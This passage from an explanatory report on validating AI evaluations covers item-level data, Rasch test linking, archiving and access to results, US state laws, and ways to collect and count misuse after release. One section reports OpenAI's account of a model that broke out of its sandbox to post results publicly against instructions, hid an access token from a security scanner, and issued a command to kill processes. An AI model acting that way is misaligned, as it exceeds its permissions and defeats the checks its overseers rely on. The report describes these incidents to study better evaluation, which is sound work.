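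They used it to survey about 102,000 results for 5,816 models. Of the roughly 50,000 combinations of model, benchmark and scoring method, 96.5% lacked at least one basic setting needed for a rerun. This is a low standard, since for most tests it covers only the temperature and the maximum answer length. For tests of agents, it also covers the evaluation plan and the limits on the run, which were missing in every case.

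For 180 pairs of model and benchmark, both developers and outside evaluators had reported scores. The developers' entries contained none of the basic settings, compared with 16.6% for the outside evaluators. The median benchmark's documentation contained only 10.7% of the information on the project's list, and no benchmark had a link to a preregistered plan, which is one of the items on the list.

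These figures describe only the public collection, much of which came from leaderboards. Some evaluators surely keep better records than they publish, but outside analysts have only the published records, and a developer's private log is little help to a regulator who doesn't know it exists.

Reuel and colleagues also found that only one party had reported a score for 98.2% of model-benchmark pairs. Where several organizations had reported scores on the same measure, the scores differed by more than 5% in 51.9% of cases. That is weaker evidence of poor practice than it seems, because the 5% threshold doesn't account for chance. On a 50-task test, two careful evaluators' scores could easily differ by that much by chance. With their item-level data, an analyst could check whether their results differed on the same tasks.

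### What single answers reveal

*AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* argues that evaluators should routinely release every answer and score. To show that this is feasible, the paper presents OpenEval, an archive of over 10.7 million responses from 444 models to more than 160,000 test items.

Their analyses use two statistics, difficulty and discrimination. An item's difficulty is the average share of the available points that models earn on it. Its discrimination is the correlation between models' scores on that item and their total scores on the other items. If strong models do no better on an item than weak ones, the item may have a flaw, such as an ambiguous question or a wrong answer key.

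They applied these statistics to 1,000 questions from MMLU-Pro, a harder successor to MMLU, using results from 72 recent models. Many questions had become easy for these models. Some discriminated poorly between stronger and weaker models even though experts had reviewed the questions, which is a good reason to check the content and the scores separately.

A typical question in bAbI, a benchmark of simple deduction, is what Emily is afraid of, given that wolves are afraid of mice and Emily is a wolf. Grouping the items by which models got them right produced groups that largely followed the correct answer. One contained only items whose answer was "sheep", and another contained almost only items whose answer was "wolf". We would not expect this if the items all measured deduction. The scores seem to depend partly on which animals a model tends to name, and an average score would hide this.

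Both analyses needed results from dozens of models. A correlation based on the four or five models in a typical government test would mean very little, so an institute can learn this much about its tasks only by pooling results with others or running many older models. Making pooling possible is the strongest reason for a shared format, and it applies even if only a few institutes can see the data.

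### Linking an old test to its replacement

Suppose new models solve most of the 50 tasks in the example, so the institute writes a harder set, and the next model solves 25 of the new 50. The old forecast sheet would put this model in the 16–30 row, but solving 25 of the harder tasks shows more ability than solving 25 of the old ones.

Test makers in education handle this by keeping some questions from the old test in the new one. A common way to use these shared questions is the Rasch model, named after the Danish mathematician Georg Rasch:

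chance of success = σ(ability − difficulty)

Ability and difficulty share a scale, and its units are called logits. Only the difference between them matters, so the zero point is arbitrary. Analysts usually put it at the average difficulty of the test's own tasks, which means that the old and new tests have different zeros. The linking constant is the distance between them:

linking constant = average difficulty of the shared tasks on the old scale − their average difficulty on the new scale

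As *Linking and Equating* (2014) explains, adding this constant to every difficulty and ability from the new test moves them onto the old scale. Here are hypothetical difficulties for five shared tasks:

| Shared task | Old scale | New scale | Difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | −1.0 | −1.8 | 0.8 |
| 2 | −0.2 | −1.1 | 0.9 |
| 3 | 0.4 | −0.3 | 0.7 |
| 4 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.8 |
| 5 | 1.4 | −0.3 | 1.7 |
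| Average | 0.30 | −0.68 | 0.98 |

The shared tasks have lower difficulties on the new scale because the tasks around them are harder. But task 5 has moved much further than the others, perhaps because somebody posted a solution online and the newer models had seen it. In *Equating and linking tests*, the manual for Winsteps, a program for Rasch analysis, recommends checking for such shifts by analyzing each test separately and plotting the shared items' difficulties against each other. One common rule removes an item if its two difficulties still differ by more than 0.3 logits after the adjustment. *Different Methods of Adjusting for Form Difficulty Under the Rasch Model*, a report from the testing company ETS, compares this rule with three other methods on simulated data. Task 5 is still off by 0.72 and the others by at most 0.28, so the staff drop task 5. Without it, the constant becomes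 0.8.

A model that solves half of the new tasks has an ability of about 0 on the new scale, which is about 0.8 on the old one. Its chance of solving an old task of average difficulty is σ(0.8), or 69%. It would solve about 33 of the 50 old tasks, depending on how much their difficulties vary. That puts it in the 31–50 row, where the forecast under general release is 1.5 cases per million account-months instead of 0.6. The sheet allows general release only if the forecast is below 1, so the link changes the decision.

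In this example, however, the estimate of the constant is imprecise. The standard error of each difficulty is roughly 2.5 divided by the square root of the number of models. With 20 models on each test and four shared tasks, the constant has a standard error of about 0.4, and its 95% interval runs from about 0 to 1.6, so the model might solve anywhere from 25 to about 40 of the old tasks. With 20 shared tasks, the standard error would be a little under 0.2. It therefore makes sense to keep a good share of the old tasks and to run as many older models as possible.

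Evaluators can link two tests by running the same older models on both. Examiners can rarely give everyone every question because people get tired, but a model can answer them all. *Adaptive Testing for LLM Evaluation* (2025) uses models in this way to put different parts of a benchmark on one scale. This works only if developers keep the old models available or evaluators have kept those models' item-level scores.

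The Rasch model also assumes that all the tasks measure one ability. *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks* (2025) uses this assumption to look for invalid questions, since it implies that success on any task should correlate positively with success on every other. In a hacking test, an AI model might be excellent at attacking websites and poor at breaking codes. If the shared tasks were mostly about websites, the constant would be wrong for the rest of the test, so the shared tasks should have the same mix of skills as the whole test.

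METR needs no linking constant because it measures difficulty by the time a person takes, and that scale stays the same when the tasks change. When it enlarged its suite from 170 to 228 tasks in January 2026, the old and new results were both in hours. But human times are hard to get. According to *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), METR had timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks that take eight hours or more, and estimated the rest. METR later found that 80% of such estimates were within a factor of four of the true time, a wide margin on the tasks that matter most for the strongest models.

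### Do tests go out of date too fast to be worth keeping?

The *February 2026 progress report* (2026) describes METR's new suite as already nearly saturated, meaning that the best models solve almost everything in it. An evaluator might reasonably ask why anyone should keep the records of a test that is useless for evaluating the next model.

Old records stay useful after newer models outgrow a test, because the outcomes concern the old model. If an institute wants to know whether its 2026 test predicted misuse in 2026, it doesn't matter that a 2027 model would get full marks. Estimating predictive validity also requires many comparisons, and old records add to them. If the institute tests two models a year and replaces its test every year, it will never have more than two paired records per test, but if it links the tests, it will have ten records on one scale after five years.

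Keeping the records also takes little work compared with running the test. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* points out that the model has already produced the answers, so the extra work is in converting, checking and storing them. It may be impossible to produce the answers again later if the developer has withdrawn the model.

The objection is right about some tasks. If every model solves a task, nobody can estimate its difficulty, so it can't help link two tests. The institute should pick shared tasks that some current models still fail, and link the tests before the old one is saturated. Errors also add up over several replacements. If each link has a standard error of 0.18 logits, four links have a combined standard error of 0.36, and eventually scores on the first and latest tests can't be compared with much precision.

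Shared tasks also have to stay secret longer than other tasks, since a leak would distort the link, as with task 5. Secrecy conflicts with releasing item-level data. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* suggests holding some items back, checking who gets access, or publishing only after a fixed delay. For linked tests, the delay would have to last until the institute retires the last test that uses the shared tasks.

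## Archiving results that cannot all be made public

The institute in the ten-day example has to store its records at least until someone compares the forecast with what happened. A public website would be the simplest archive, but some of the transcripts contain working attack code. Keeping everything private would be easy and safe, but then nobody outside the institute could check the test.

### Four reasons for secrecy

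The most obvious reason to withhold results is hazardous content, since a transcript may contain a working attack or a method for growing a pathogen. McKernon, Glasser and colleagues (2024), in *AI Model Registries*, also worry that capability test results could help malicious actors work out how to misuse a model. That is plausible for a report that describes which attacks succeeded, but much less so for a bare score.

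Trade secrets belong mostly to the developer. They include details of an unreleased model, how its safeguards work, and sometimes the model's full reasoning, which competitors could use to train their own models. Governments may classify parts of a record, especially if tasks draw on intelligence about real weapons programs. Test questions can also leak into the training data of later models, which could then score well by remembering the answers.

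| Reason | Parts it covers | Parts that could usually be open | How long it lasts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hazardous content | Transcripts with working attacks or dangerous methods, and some tasks | Scores, settings, forecast sheet | For attack code, until people fix the flaw; for biology, perhaps indefinitely |
| Trade secrets | Model details, full reasoning, workings of safeguards | Scores, tasks, message limits | Until the information loses its commercial value |
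| Classification | Tasks and grading based on secret intelligence, and sometimes the finding itself | Sometimes only a hash and a date | Until the government declassifies it |
| Leaked questions | Tasks, answers, and transcripts, which quote the tasks | Scores, settings, forecast sheet | Until the institute retires the last test that uses the tasks |

Unless the finding itself is classified, the scores can nearly always be public. In the example, they form a grid of 50 tasks by five attempts, or 250 ones and zeros. If staff replace the task names with code numbers, an attacker can learn almost nothing from the grid. An outsider with similar grids for several models could still calculate each task's difficulty and check the link between an old test and its replacement, as long as each task has the same code number in every grid. Giving each task a broad label, such as "website" or "code-breaking",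 would also help.

Finding cheating requires transcripts, so the grid isn't enough for that. Producing the grid also takes a little work, because an Inspect log stores each task's text and target answer next to its score. Staff would have to export the scores separately, and they should do so before moving on to the next model.

### Who should keep the records

| Keeper | Access for outsiders | Independence | Continuity | Legal protection |
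| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Developer | Whatever the developer allows | Low, since a failed forecast may embarrass it | Depends on the company's survival and priorities | Good for its own secrets |
| Government institute | Vetted researchers, if it sets up a process | Independent of the developer, but not of politics | Usually long, but mandates change | Can hold classified records; may need an exemption from public-records law |
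| Independent body | Potentially good | Depends on who pays | Depends on funding | Mostly contracts |
| Public repository | Complete | High once the records are public | Good if others hold copies | None for secrets |

A government institute has a large advantage because the same staff might see both the pre-release and post-release halves of a paired record. According to CIO Dive, CAISI's agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI let it test models before release and continue to assess them afterward.

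But government arrangements change. The US AI Safety Institute became CAISI in June 2025, as NIST notes. Its earlier agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic have been renegotiated to reflect new directives, according to OrangeSlices AI's *DOC NIST's CAISI signs agreements regarding frontier AI national security testing*. A testing agreement should state what happens to old records if either side ends it.

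McKernon and colleagues want governments to run their proposed registry with little outsourcing, partly to build technical expertise. They point to the credit-rating agencies, whose ratings contributed to the 2008 financial crisis, and to Boeing, where investigators blamed shortcomings in certification. In both cases, somebody had a financial stake in the verdict. That is a good argument against letting developers, or firms that depend on them, keep the only copy of the results, but a weaker one against a nonprofit with separate funding. Governments also lose data, and the same report mentions the 2015 breach of the US Office of Personnel Management, which affected 22.1 million records.

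Keeping the record in several places seems better than choosing one keeper. The developer and the institute would each hold a full copy, so neither could lose or change it unnoticed. The score grid, the forecast sheet and the hashes would go in a public repository.

### Letting researchers use closed records

The most common compromise is to publish a summary and restrict access to the rest. European chemical regulation does roughly this, letting the public see how a chemical is classified and labeled, but not its full composition or how companies make it. The weakness is that someone has to choose what goes into the summary. According to NIST, OpenAI and Anthropic published posts about the improvements that resulted after CAISI and the UK institute found security problems in the companies' systems. Such posts are useful, but readers learn about the problems from the companies that had them.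 For checking forecasts, a summary should contain at least the forecast, the exact model version and the score grid, with the outcome added later.

In a secure research room, vetted researchers see the real records on the keeper's computers, and staff check whatever they want to take out. Statistical agencies have long used such rooms for census and tax data. They suit transcripts because a person may need to read an attempt closely to decide whether the model cheated. They are slow, and their usefulness depends heavily on the rules. A researcher who can read but not copy anything or run programs could spot a bad transcript but could not repeat METR's analyses.

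A keeper can also let researchers query records without seeing them. The researcher writes an analysis program and tests it on made-up data in the same format. The keeper checks the program, runs it on the real records, and returns only the result. For example, a researcher could ask how many of the 250 attempts ended because the model ran out of messages.

Even so, answers can reveal more than the keeper intended. Suppose a researcher asks for the share of tasks solved and gets 27 out of 50, then asks for the same share without task 17 and gets 26 out of 49. She now knows the model solved task 17. This hardly matters if the score grid is already public, but the same method could expose a single customer in usage records. Keepers can refuse questions about groups that differ by only a few records, or add random noise to the answers. Noise makes the results of a small test noticeably less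 precise. The sampling error on 50 tasks is already about 3.5 tasks, and noise with a standard deviation of 3 tasks would raise the total to about 4.6.

CAISI began working on methods of this kind in 2026. Its cooperative research agreement with OpenMined, a nonprofit that develops software for secure computation between organizations, covers research on evaluations in which the data, the model or the benchmark must stay confidential. According to NIST's *CAISI signs CRADA with OpenMined to Enable Secure AI Evaluations* (2026), the work will use OpenMined's PySyft software and inform voluntary standards. The announcement mentions how hard it is to get real-world or sensitive data for evaluations meant to "reflect or predict real-world deployments", so the research may eventually help with outcomes too. But the research concerns how to run evaluations, and the announcement includes no plan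 for storing the results or giving later researchers access, though someone could perhaps adapt the software to an archive.

Delayed release takes few resources and suits test questions and many trade secrets. It works badly for biology, where a dangerous method may be just as dangerous in ten years. The agreement can tie release to a date or to an event, such as the test's retirement. Records should then open automatically unless someone gives a written reason to keep them closed, because busy staff may never review them.

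The last design is a published hash, which the institute already uses for its plan and its log. But if the institute publishes one hash for the entire log, anyone who wants to check a single transcript needs the entire log. A better method is a Merkle tree. The institute hashes each of the 250 transcripts, hashes those hashes together in pairs, and repeats this until one hash is left, which it publishes. To prove later that a transcript was in the archive, it shows the transcript and eight other hashes, from which anyone can recompute the published one.

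People can guess the contents of a short file from its hash. If the file contains only a score out of 50, anyone can hash all 51 possible scores and see which one matches. Staff should therefore add a long random string to the file before hashing it and keep the string secret until they open the record. A published hash proves only that nobody has changed the file since the hash was published. It can't show that the file was accurate, or that the evaluators didn't run the test three times and hash the result they liked.

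### A national registry of models

McKernon and colleagues propose that national governments keep registries of frontier models, meaning the most capable ones. Developers would have to register a qualifying model before deploying it, and the entry would cover:

- the developer, and whether the model is open-source
- the model's size, architecture, training data and computing power
- general information about hardware, and how the developer protects the model
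- the model's functions
- the methods and results of any evaluations that the developer ran
- how the developer monitors the model after release

The registry would therefore include evaluation results, but developers wouldn't have to run any particular test. In 2024, McKernon and colleagues thought evaluations were too immature to standardize and suggested requiring them once better ones existed. They say a registry could request details such as test methods, red-teaming results and, "where possible", results for each task. A developer that ran few tests or kept only averages would have little to file.

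Developers would confirm or update their entries twice a year. To save effort, they could group models into families and maintain information for only the most capable models on each key measure. This makes sense for a regulator watching for new dangers, but it would be a mistake in an archive for checking forecasts, because the older models have a long history of use.

At first, only approved people in government could see the registry's entries, though the public could look up whether a developer had registered a model. Companies that use frontier models would have to check that the models were registered, and developers who failed to register could face fines based on their annual turnover. McKernon and colleagues argue that a confidential registry would be quicker to set up and meet less resistance. They are probably right, but outside researchers could not check the entries without one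 of the access designs above.

The registry would give each model a unique identifier. It would not necessarily hold incident reports, but McKernon and colleagues suggest connecting it to a mandatory incident database. The identifier may be the most useful part of the proposal for validation, because it would let someone match an evaluation with outcomes that a different office recorded years later. Each version of a model would need its own identifier.

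From January 1, 2027, New York will require large developers to file a disclosure statement with a new state office and renew it every two years. The office will publish a list of the developers who have filed. New York State Senate's *Large frontier developer disclosure* (2026) lists the statement's contents as the developer's names, addresses, owners and contact people. This is much less than a registry would record, since none of these items concerns a particular model or its test results.

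### What the law makes developers keep

New York came close to requiring a proper archive. The original text of its Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, reproduced in Counsel Stack's *Transparency requirements regarding frontier model training and use*, would have required large developers to record their specific tests and results "as and when reasonably possible", in enough detail for third parties to replicate the testing procedure. Developers would have had to keep these records for as long as the model was deployed, plus five years.

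The governor signed the act in December 2025, and Digital Policy Alert's *Responsible AI Safety and Education Act* lists it as in force from March 19, 2026. Eight days later, she signed an amendment she had negotiated with lawmakers, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The amendment, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, repealed the original article and replaced it with one that has no such duty.

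The new rules take effect on January 1, 2027. They apply most fully to developers with annual revenue above $500 million and to models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. When such a developer releases a new model, it must publish summaries of its catastrophic risk assessments, their results, and the involvement of outside evaluators. *Transparency requirements* (New York State Senate, 2026) lets the developer redact a document to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. The developer must describe and justify each redaction as far as those concerns allow, and keep the unredacted information for five years.

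On a plain reading, this duty covers only what the developer removed from a published document. If it writes a two-page summary and blacks out one paragraph, it must keep that paragraph. The 250 transcripts behind the summary were never in the document, so the developer could delete them. The provision also doesn't specify when the five years begin, whereas the original counted them from the end of deployment.

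California's SB 53 has the same gap if Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* is right that the two states mandate identical frameworks and transparency reports. New York could still ask for more without new legislation, because the state office may consider further reporting or publication requirements that would promote safety and transparency (Public.Law, *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1429*, 2026).

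An Illinois act signed on July 6, 2026, requires large developers to hire an independent auditor every year (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). The requirement takes effect on January 1, 2028, according to Wilson Sonsini. The most detailed rules on access to records are in the engrossed bill, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, which is an earlier version than the one the governor signed. Under that version, auditors see all materials reasonably necessary for their work, including unredacted versions of published documents, but the developer may make them work on its premises and restrict note-taking and copying. The developer must also keep the full audit report for as long as a model is deployed plus five years, and publish a redacted copy within 30 days of receiving the report.

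This arrangement gives only the auditor access to the restricted material. The auditor could usefully discover that a published summary misrepresents a test, but the audit assesses compliance with the law, not whether the test predicted anything. The auditor may also be unable to take away the data that a later analyst would need. The bill requires the developer to keep the audit report but doesn't require it to keep the evaluation records that the auditor examined.

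The European Union asks for more. Under Article 55 of its AI Act, as McKernon and colleagues describe it, developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" must evaluate them in line with the state of the art. Developers can sign a voluntary code of practice to help show that they comply. Signatories are expected to keep a detailed description of the evaluations and their results for ten years and to give it to the EU's AI Office on request. This description is better than a public summary, but it may still leave out the item-level data.

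### Results that nobody files and models that nobody can rerun

An archive that contains only the results people chose to file can be badly misleading, even if it is secure and well organized. Medicine has had the same problem with unreported clinical trials. Suppose that a model would solve 33 of 50 tasks on average in the hypothetical test. Its developer runs five different sets of 50 similar tasks and files only the lowest score. That score will be about 29 on average, which moves the model from the row for restricted access to the row for general release. If misuse then turns out higher than forecast, analysts will wrongly blame the test instead of the selective filing.

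The institute should open the archive entry before it runs the evaluation. It requests an entry number, attaches the hash of its plan, and must later file either a result or a reason why there is none. Anyone can then count the unfinished entries, even if their contents are secret. The agreement with the developer should also state that neither side can withdraw an entry because it dislikes the score.

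This won't catch private tests that a developer never registers, and current state laws don't ensure that those tests are published. New York requires developers to publish summaries of the assessments they conduct under their own risk frameworks, but only when they release a model. A developer that shelves a model after alarming test results may never have to publish anything about those tests. A shelved model has no public outcomes to compare with a forecast, but its scores would still help to estimate how difficult the tasks are.

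The other loss happens when a developer withdraws a model. Analysts can rescore old transcripts, but they can't find out what the model would have done with more time or better tools. In the example, the staff wanted to rerun the developer's previous model with the higher message limit, which they can do only if someone can still run it.

Storing a model's weights (the learned numbers that make it up) is cheap, since a trillion parameters at one byte each take up a terabyte. It is harder to keep the software that runs the model, the right hardware and the exact versions of its safeguards, while protecting the files from theft. Anthropic said in November 2025 that it would preserve the weights of its publicly released models for at least as long as the company exists. This makes it possible to rerun evaluations, but doesn't give outside evaluators the right to do so. New York's law requires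 large developers to describe how they protect unreleased weights from theft, but doesn't require them to keep the weights of models they retire.

An institute's testing agreements could ask developers to rerun retired models on request for a fixed period, such as five years. The developer would operate the model, so the weights would never leave its computers. The institute could also ask for notice before a developer retires a model. With 60 days' notice, staff could run the model on every current test and on a draft of the next one. Its scores would help link the current tests to the next one even if nobody could run the model again.

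## Collecting outcomes after a model is released

The forecast sheet for the ten-day test lists one outcome, the misuse cases that two of the developer's investigators confirm from the logs. Forecasts about dangerous medical advice, or about a model that ignores its users' instructions, need different data, much of which belongs to people who were not involved in the test.

### Where outcome data come from

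The developer's logs of what users asked and how the model answered are the best source of data on common problems. Staff can read a random sample and calculate a rate directly, because the sample includes conversations in which nothing went wrong. If a model gives a dangerous answer in one of every 1,000 conversations, a sample of 100,000 will contain about 100 such answers, enough to estimate the rate to within about 20%.

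Random sampling works badly for rare misuse. At the sheet's forecast of 0.6 confirmed cases per million account-months, 60 million account-months would contain 36 cases, and a random 1% of accounts would on average contain fewer than one. Investigators therefore have to concentrate on accounts that the misuse filter flags, and they learn little about the accounts it misses. Logs also give little evidence of what people do with an answer. For example, a log may contain working attack code without showing whether anyone ran it. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, a NIST report by Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026), also quotes a warning that Clio, Anthropic's tool for finding patterns in its traffic, can't definitively determine what a user intended.

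Developers also publish reports on misuse they have caught. Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, cite one that Anthropic published in November 2025 about a cyber espionage campaign. Such a report can follow one attacker across many conversations, which a random sample can't. But the developer chooses what to publish, and a rise in reported cases could mean more misuse or just more investigators. A developer could estimate how much it misses by having two teams search separately. If one team finds 30 cases, the other finds 24, and 18 are on both lists, the total is probably about 30 × 24 / 18 = 40. This estimate is too low if both teams start from the same alerts, because neither will find the cases that trigger no alert.

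Public incident databases cover harms that happen outside any developer's logs. The best known are the AI Incident Database, which takes submissions, and the OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor, which collects news stories. Mengesha and colleagues write that such databases capture only a fraction of harms and favor dramatic events reported in English. Raw counts can also overstate the number of cases. When Mengesha and colleagues searched the OECD monitor for US cases of chatbots encouraging self-harm or failing to discourage it, they found 8 entries for 2024 and 77 for 2025. After they removed duplicates and stories about general trends, one individual case was left for 2024 and three for 2025.

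User complaints can reveal problems that nobody thought to forecast. In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, and users began posting examples of it endorsing conspiracy theories and encouraging people to stop taking their medication. OpenAI withdrew the update about a week later. Dai, Raji and colleagues (2026), in *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation*, point out that this fault was easy to notice because it seemed to affect everyone and produced funny or alarming posts. A less striking fault that affects only a small group might never spread online.

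Dai and colleagues propose a permanent reporting scheme for each AI system, whose operator would collect individual reports, look for patterns and act on them, much as health agencies do with vaccine side effects. The developer, a customer such as a hospital, or an outside body could run it. Dai and colleagues know of no such public scheme in mainstream use for AI. Reports would still be a poor way to estimate how often problems occur, because most people don't complain. One participant in NIST's workshops expected people to ignore pop-up surveys unless they were unhappy.

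In a field study, researchers watch people use the model for real work, ideally alongside a similar group without it. This comparison shows more directly than any of the other sources what people would have managed without the model. However, a study of a few hundred volunteers is too small to measure rare misuse, and field studies are slow to start. Another workshop participant complained that organizations can take months to approve even studies that are exempt from the rules on human subjects. In the ten-day example, researchers would have to get approval before the model arrived and fill in its version later.

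### Failures that OpenAI found during internal use

Developers often use a model themselves before they release it. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 20, 2026) describes how limited internal use of a new model, designed to work on its own for very long periods, exposed failures that its pre-deployment evaluations had not captured.

One failure occurred during an internal test on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. OpenAI had told the model to post its results only to the company's Slack, but the contest's instructions say to submit them on GitHub, which is public. The model spent an hour looking for a weakness in its sandbox, the closed environment that should have kept it off the internet, then found one and posted the result publicly. Earlier models had given up when the sandbox blocked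 them.

In another case, the model tried to obtain other systems' private solutions to a problem it was working on. A security scanner blocked it after detecting an access token, a kind of password. The model split the token into two disguised pieces and reassembled them while its program was running, so the scanner never read the whole token. It told the user, and wrote in its reasoning, that it was doing this to get around the scanner. Each step could look acceptable on its own, so checks on single actions were a weak defense.

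OpenAI paused access and turned the failures it had observed into new adversarial evaluations. It also found that its models forgot instructions during long runs, and trained this one to remember them better. It added a monitor that follows each whole session and can pause it. Before restoring limited access, OpenAI tested the new safeguards by replaying a small set of the situations in which the model had misbehaved. The safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehavior than before, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be low severity. One of the misses was a command to kill every process the model had permission to kill, but the command timed out before it ran.

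This is the revision step of the chain, and OpenAI deserves credit for describing it, but its account is weak evidence that the new evaluations predict anything. OpenAI writes that improving on them led to safer behavior in use, but doesn't give the number of sessions or incidents before or after. The replay used situations that OpenAI had already learned from, and the model doesn't always repeat a mistake when a situation is replayed. OpenAI could have set aside a third of the incidents, built the evaluations from the rest, and checked whether scores on those evaluations predicted behavior in the situations it had set aside.

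Internal use also provides little evidence about outsiders who want to do harm, since employees rarely try to misuse the model. It is most informative about misbehavior the model might show with any user.

### Matching an outcome to the tested version

Product names are a poor guide to whether an outcome comes from the version that the evaluators tested. The GPT-4o update was in use for about a week and had the same name as the versions before and after it. Mengesha and colleagues estimate from OpenAI's figures that GPT-5 gave undesired replies to about 20% of difficult conversations about self-harm when it came out in August 2025, and to about 8% after an update in October. Outcomes labeled "GPT-5, 2025" would mix the two versions.

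| Source | Who holds it | How to find the version |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Sampled traffic | The developer, or whoever runs the model on their own computers | Each log entry should name the model version and the safeguards in force |
| Misuse reports | The developer | Investigators list the versions that the account used, and which one gave the harmful answer |
| Public incident databases | The groups that run them | News stories seldom say; someone has to ask the developer, giving the date and product |
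| User reports | The developer, a customer or an outside body | A report button can attach the version; an outside scheme should ask for the date, time and transcript |
| Field studies | The researchers | They agree on a fixed version with the developer and log every request |
| Internal use | The developer | The logs show it, but the released version may differ |

Some cases will remain unmatched, and staff should report these separately instead of dropping them or guessing the version. If the version is unknown in six of 36 cases, the rate for 60 million account-months is between 0.5 and 0.6 per million, which is precise enough for the sheet. If it is unknown in 30, the rate could be anywhere from 0.1 to 0.6 per million, which is too wide a range to check the forecast properly.

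Outcomes are harder to collect for models with published weights, because anyone can download and run them and nobody has all the logs. Users can also alter the models or remove their safeguards.

### Counts need exposure

A raw count of incidents depends on how often people notice and report them, how much people use the model, and how often each use goes wrong. A forecast of a rate concerns only the last of these. Suppose the institute tests two models, and each solves 25 of the 50 tasks. The forecast for each is 0.6 cases per million account-months, with an interval of 0.2 to 1.5. In the 90 days after release, investigators confirm 36 cases for each model.

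| | Model A | Model B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Confirmed misuse cases | 36 | 36 |
| Account-months | 60 million | 6 million |
| Cases per million account-months | 0.6 | 6 |
| Share of account-months with any hacking request | 1% | 10% |
| Cases per million account-months with a hacking request | 60 | 60 |

The forecast was right for model A, but model B's rate was four times the upper end of the interval. Comparing the two counts would have shown no difference.

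The last two rows suggest that model B might be popular with security professionals, so hacking requests are ten times as common, while the rate among accounts that make such requests is the same for both models. In that case, the test measured reasonably well how much a model helps people who ask for such help, but the institute's staff guessed wrong about who would use model B. They should collect both denominators, although the filed forecast must still be scored using the one on the sheet.

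Mengesha and colleagues build their framework around this separation. An analyst first writes a question that specifies the subjects, their opportunity for harm, the risk event to count, and the time period. For the hacking example, the question could be "Among active accounts that ask for help with hacking, how many produce a confirmed misuse case within 90 days?" The analyst then estimates exposure and harm separately for two periods, using direct measurements if they exist, combinations of partial sources if they don't, and expert judgment as a last resort. If experts can't narrow the range to within a factor of 100, the analyst gives no estimate.

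The two trends together place the problem in one of four categories. It is "escalating" if exposure and harm per use are both rising, and "mitigating" if exposure is rising but harm per use is falling. It is "concentrating" if exposure is falling but harm per use is rising, and "receding" if both are falling. If the trends are too weak or uncertain, the problem is unclassifiable.

Mengesha and colleagues' main example is US users who talk to chatbots about suicide or self-harm. OpenAI reported that about 0.15% of its weekly users have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. Mengesha and colleagues combined this figure with estimates of how many Americans use chatbots, and estimated that there were about 4 million such conversations in 2024 and 12 million in 2025. They estimated that the chatbot's reply encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it in 2.4 million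 of them in 2024 and 4 million in 2025. Harmful replies rose by about two-thirds, but their share of the conversations fell from 60% to 33%. Allowing for rough uncertainties, they put the probability of "mitigating" at 59%, "unclassifiable" at 32% and "escalating" at 10%.

This is a sensible way to estimate a rough trend from poor data. It would not help validate OpenAI's tests, though, because it estimates harm by multiplying exposure by the share of harmful replies in OpenAI's own assessment of its models on difficult conversations. The estimate would therefore agree with the assessment even if the assessment were wrong.

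The framework also works poorly for deliberate misuse, because attackers hide their activity and failed attacks usually go unreported. Mengesha and colleagues could not classify the trend for cyberattacks or deepfake scams, and they could classify the trend for voice-cloning fraud only by using a weak measure of exposure. The developer's logs are therefore hard to replace for checking a forecast about hacking, because they record at least some attempts.

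### When the same grader marks the test and the outcome

Psychologists call it criterion contamination when the outcome used to judge a test (the criterion) is tied to the test in a way that makes the two agree for the wrong reason. *Safe Resemblance, Silent Propagation* (Xiao, 2026) describes an example from depression research. A language model predicted patients' depression scores better from the diagnostic interview that also determined those scores than from interviews about their lives. That advantage did not carry over when researchers compared the predictions with the patients' independent self-reports.

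Decision-driven evaluations could easily have this problem, because AI models now do much of the grading. Suppose the institute uses an AI grader to decide whether attack code works, and the developer uses the same grader to decide which suspicious conversations to count as misuse. The grader tends to approve code that is long and well commented. Model A writes such code and model B doesn't, but 30% of the code from each model works. The grader passes 45% of model A's code and 30% of model B's, both in the test and after release. The test seems to have predicted perfectly that model A would cause more harm, but the same grading error produced the difference both times.

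The remedy is to get the outcome from a source that doesn't share the test's errors, such as running the code in a closed environment or collecting reports from victims. Human investigators also help if they don't know the model's test score; otherwise, they may look harder at a model they expect to be dangerous. The developer should also check whether the filter that flags suspicious accounts was trained on the evaluation's transcripts. If it was, it will be best at finding the kinds of misuse the evaluators had already thought of.

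Independently checking every case is too expensive, but checking a sample is enough to correct the grader's count. Suppose the grader labels 300 of 1,000 suspicious conversations as misuse. Experts check 100 of those and confirm 60, then check 100 of the other 700 and find 5 cases of misuse that the grader missed. The estimated total is then 300 × 0.60 + 700 × 0.05 = 215 rather than 300, with a standard error of about 20. Experts have to repeat this for each model, because the grader may make more errors on one model's answers than on another's.

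The experts and the grader must also label the same conversations. Xiao shows mathematically that a detector can agree perfectly with a stand-in label and still be arbitrarily bad at detecting the behavior that matters. The size of this gap can be measured only on cases that have both labels.

### What NIST heard from practitioners

Rao and colleagues' report (NIST AI 800-4) is the fullest account so far of why monitoring is hard. It draws on three workshops that CAISI held in April and May 2025, one for federal staff, one for invited outside experts and a large one for members of a NIST consortium. The report gives total attendance as over 250, but its figures for the three events add up to 216. Two reviewers sorted participants' statements by topic, and staff did the same with excerpts from 87 papers.

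This produced six categories of monitoring:

- Functionality: whether the system still works as intended
- Operational: whether the service stays up and runs consistently
- Human factors: how people interact with the system, and whether its outputs are good
- Security: whether attackers can exploit or misuse it
- Compliance: whether it follows laws and rules
- Large-scale impacts: wider effects on people and society

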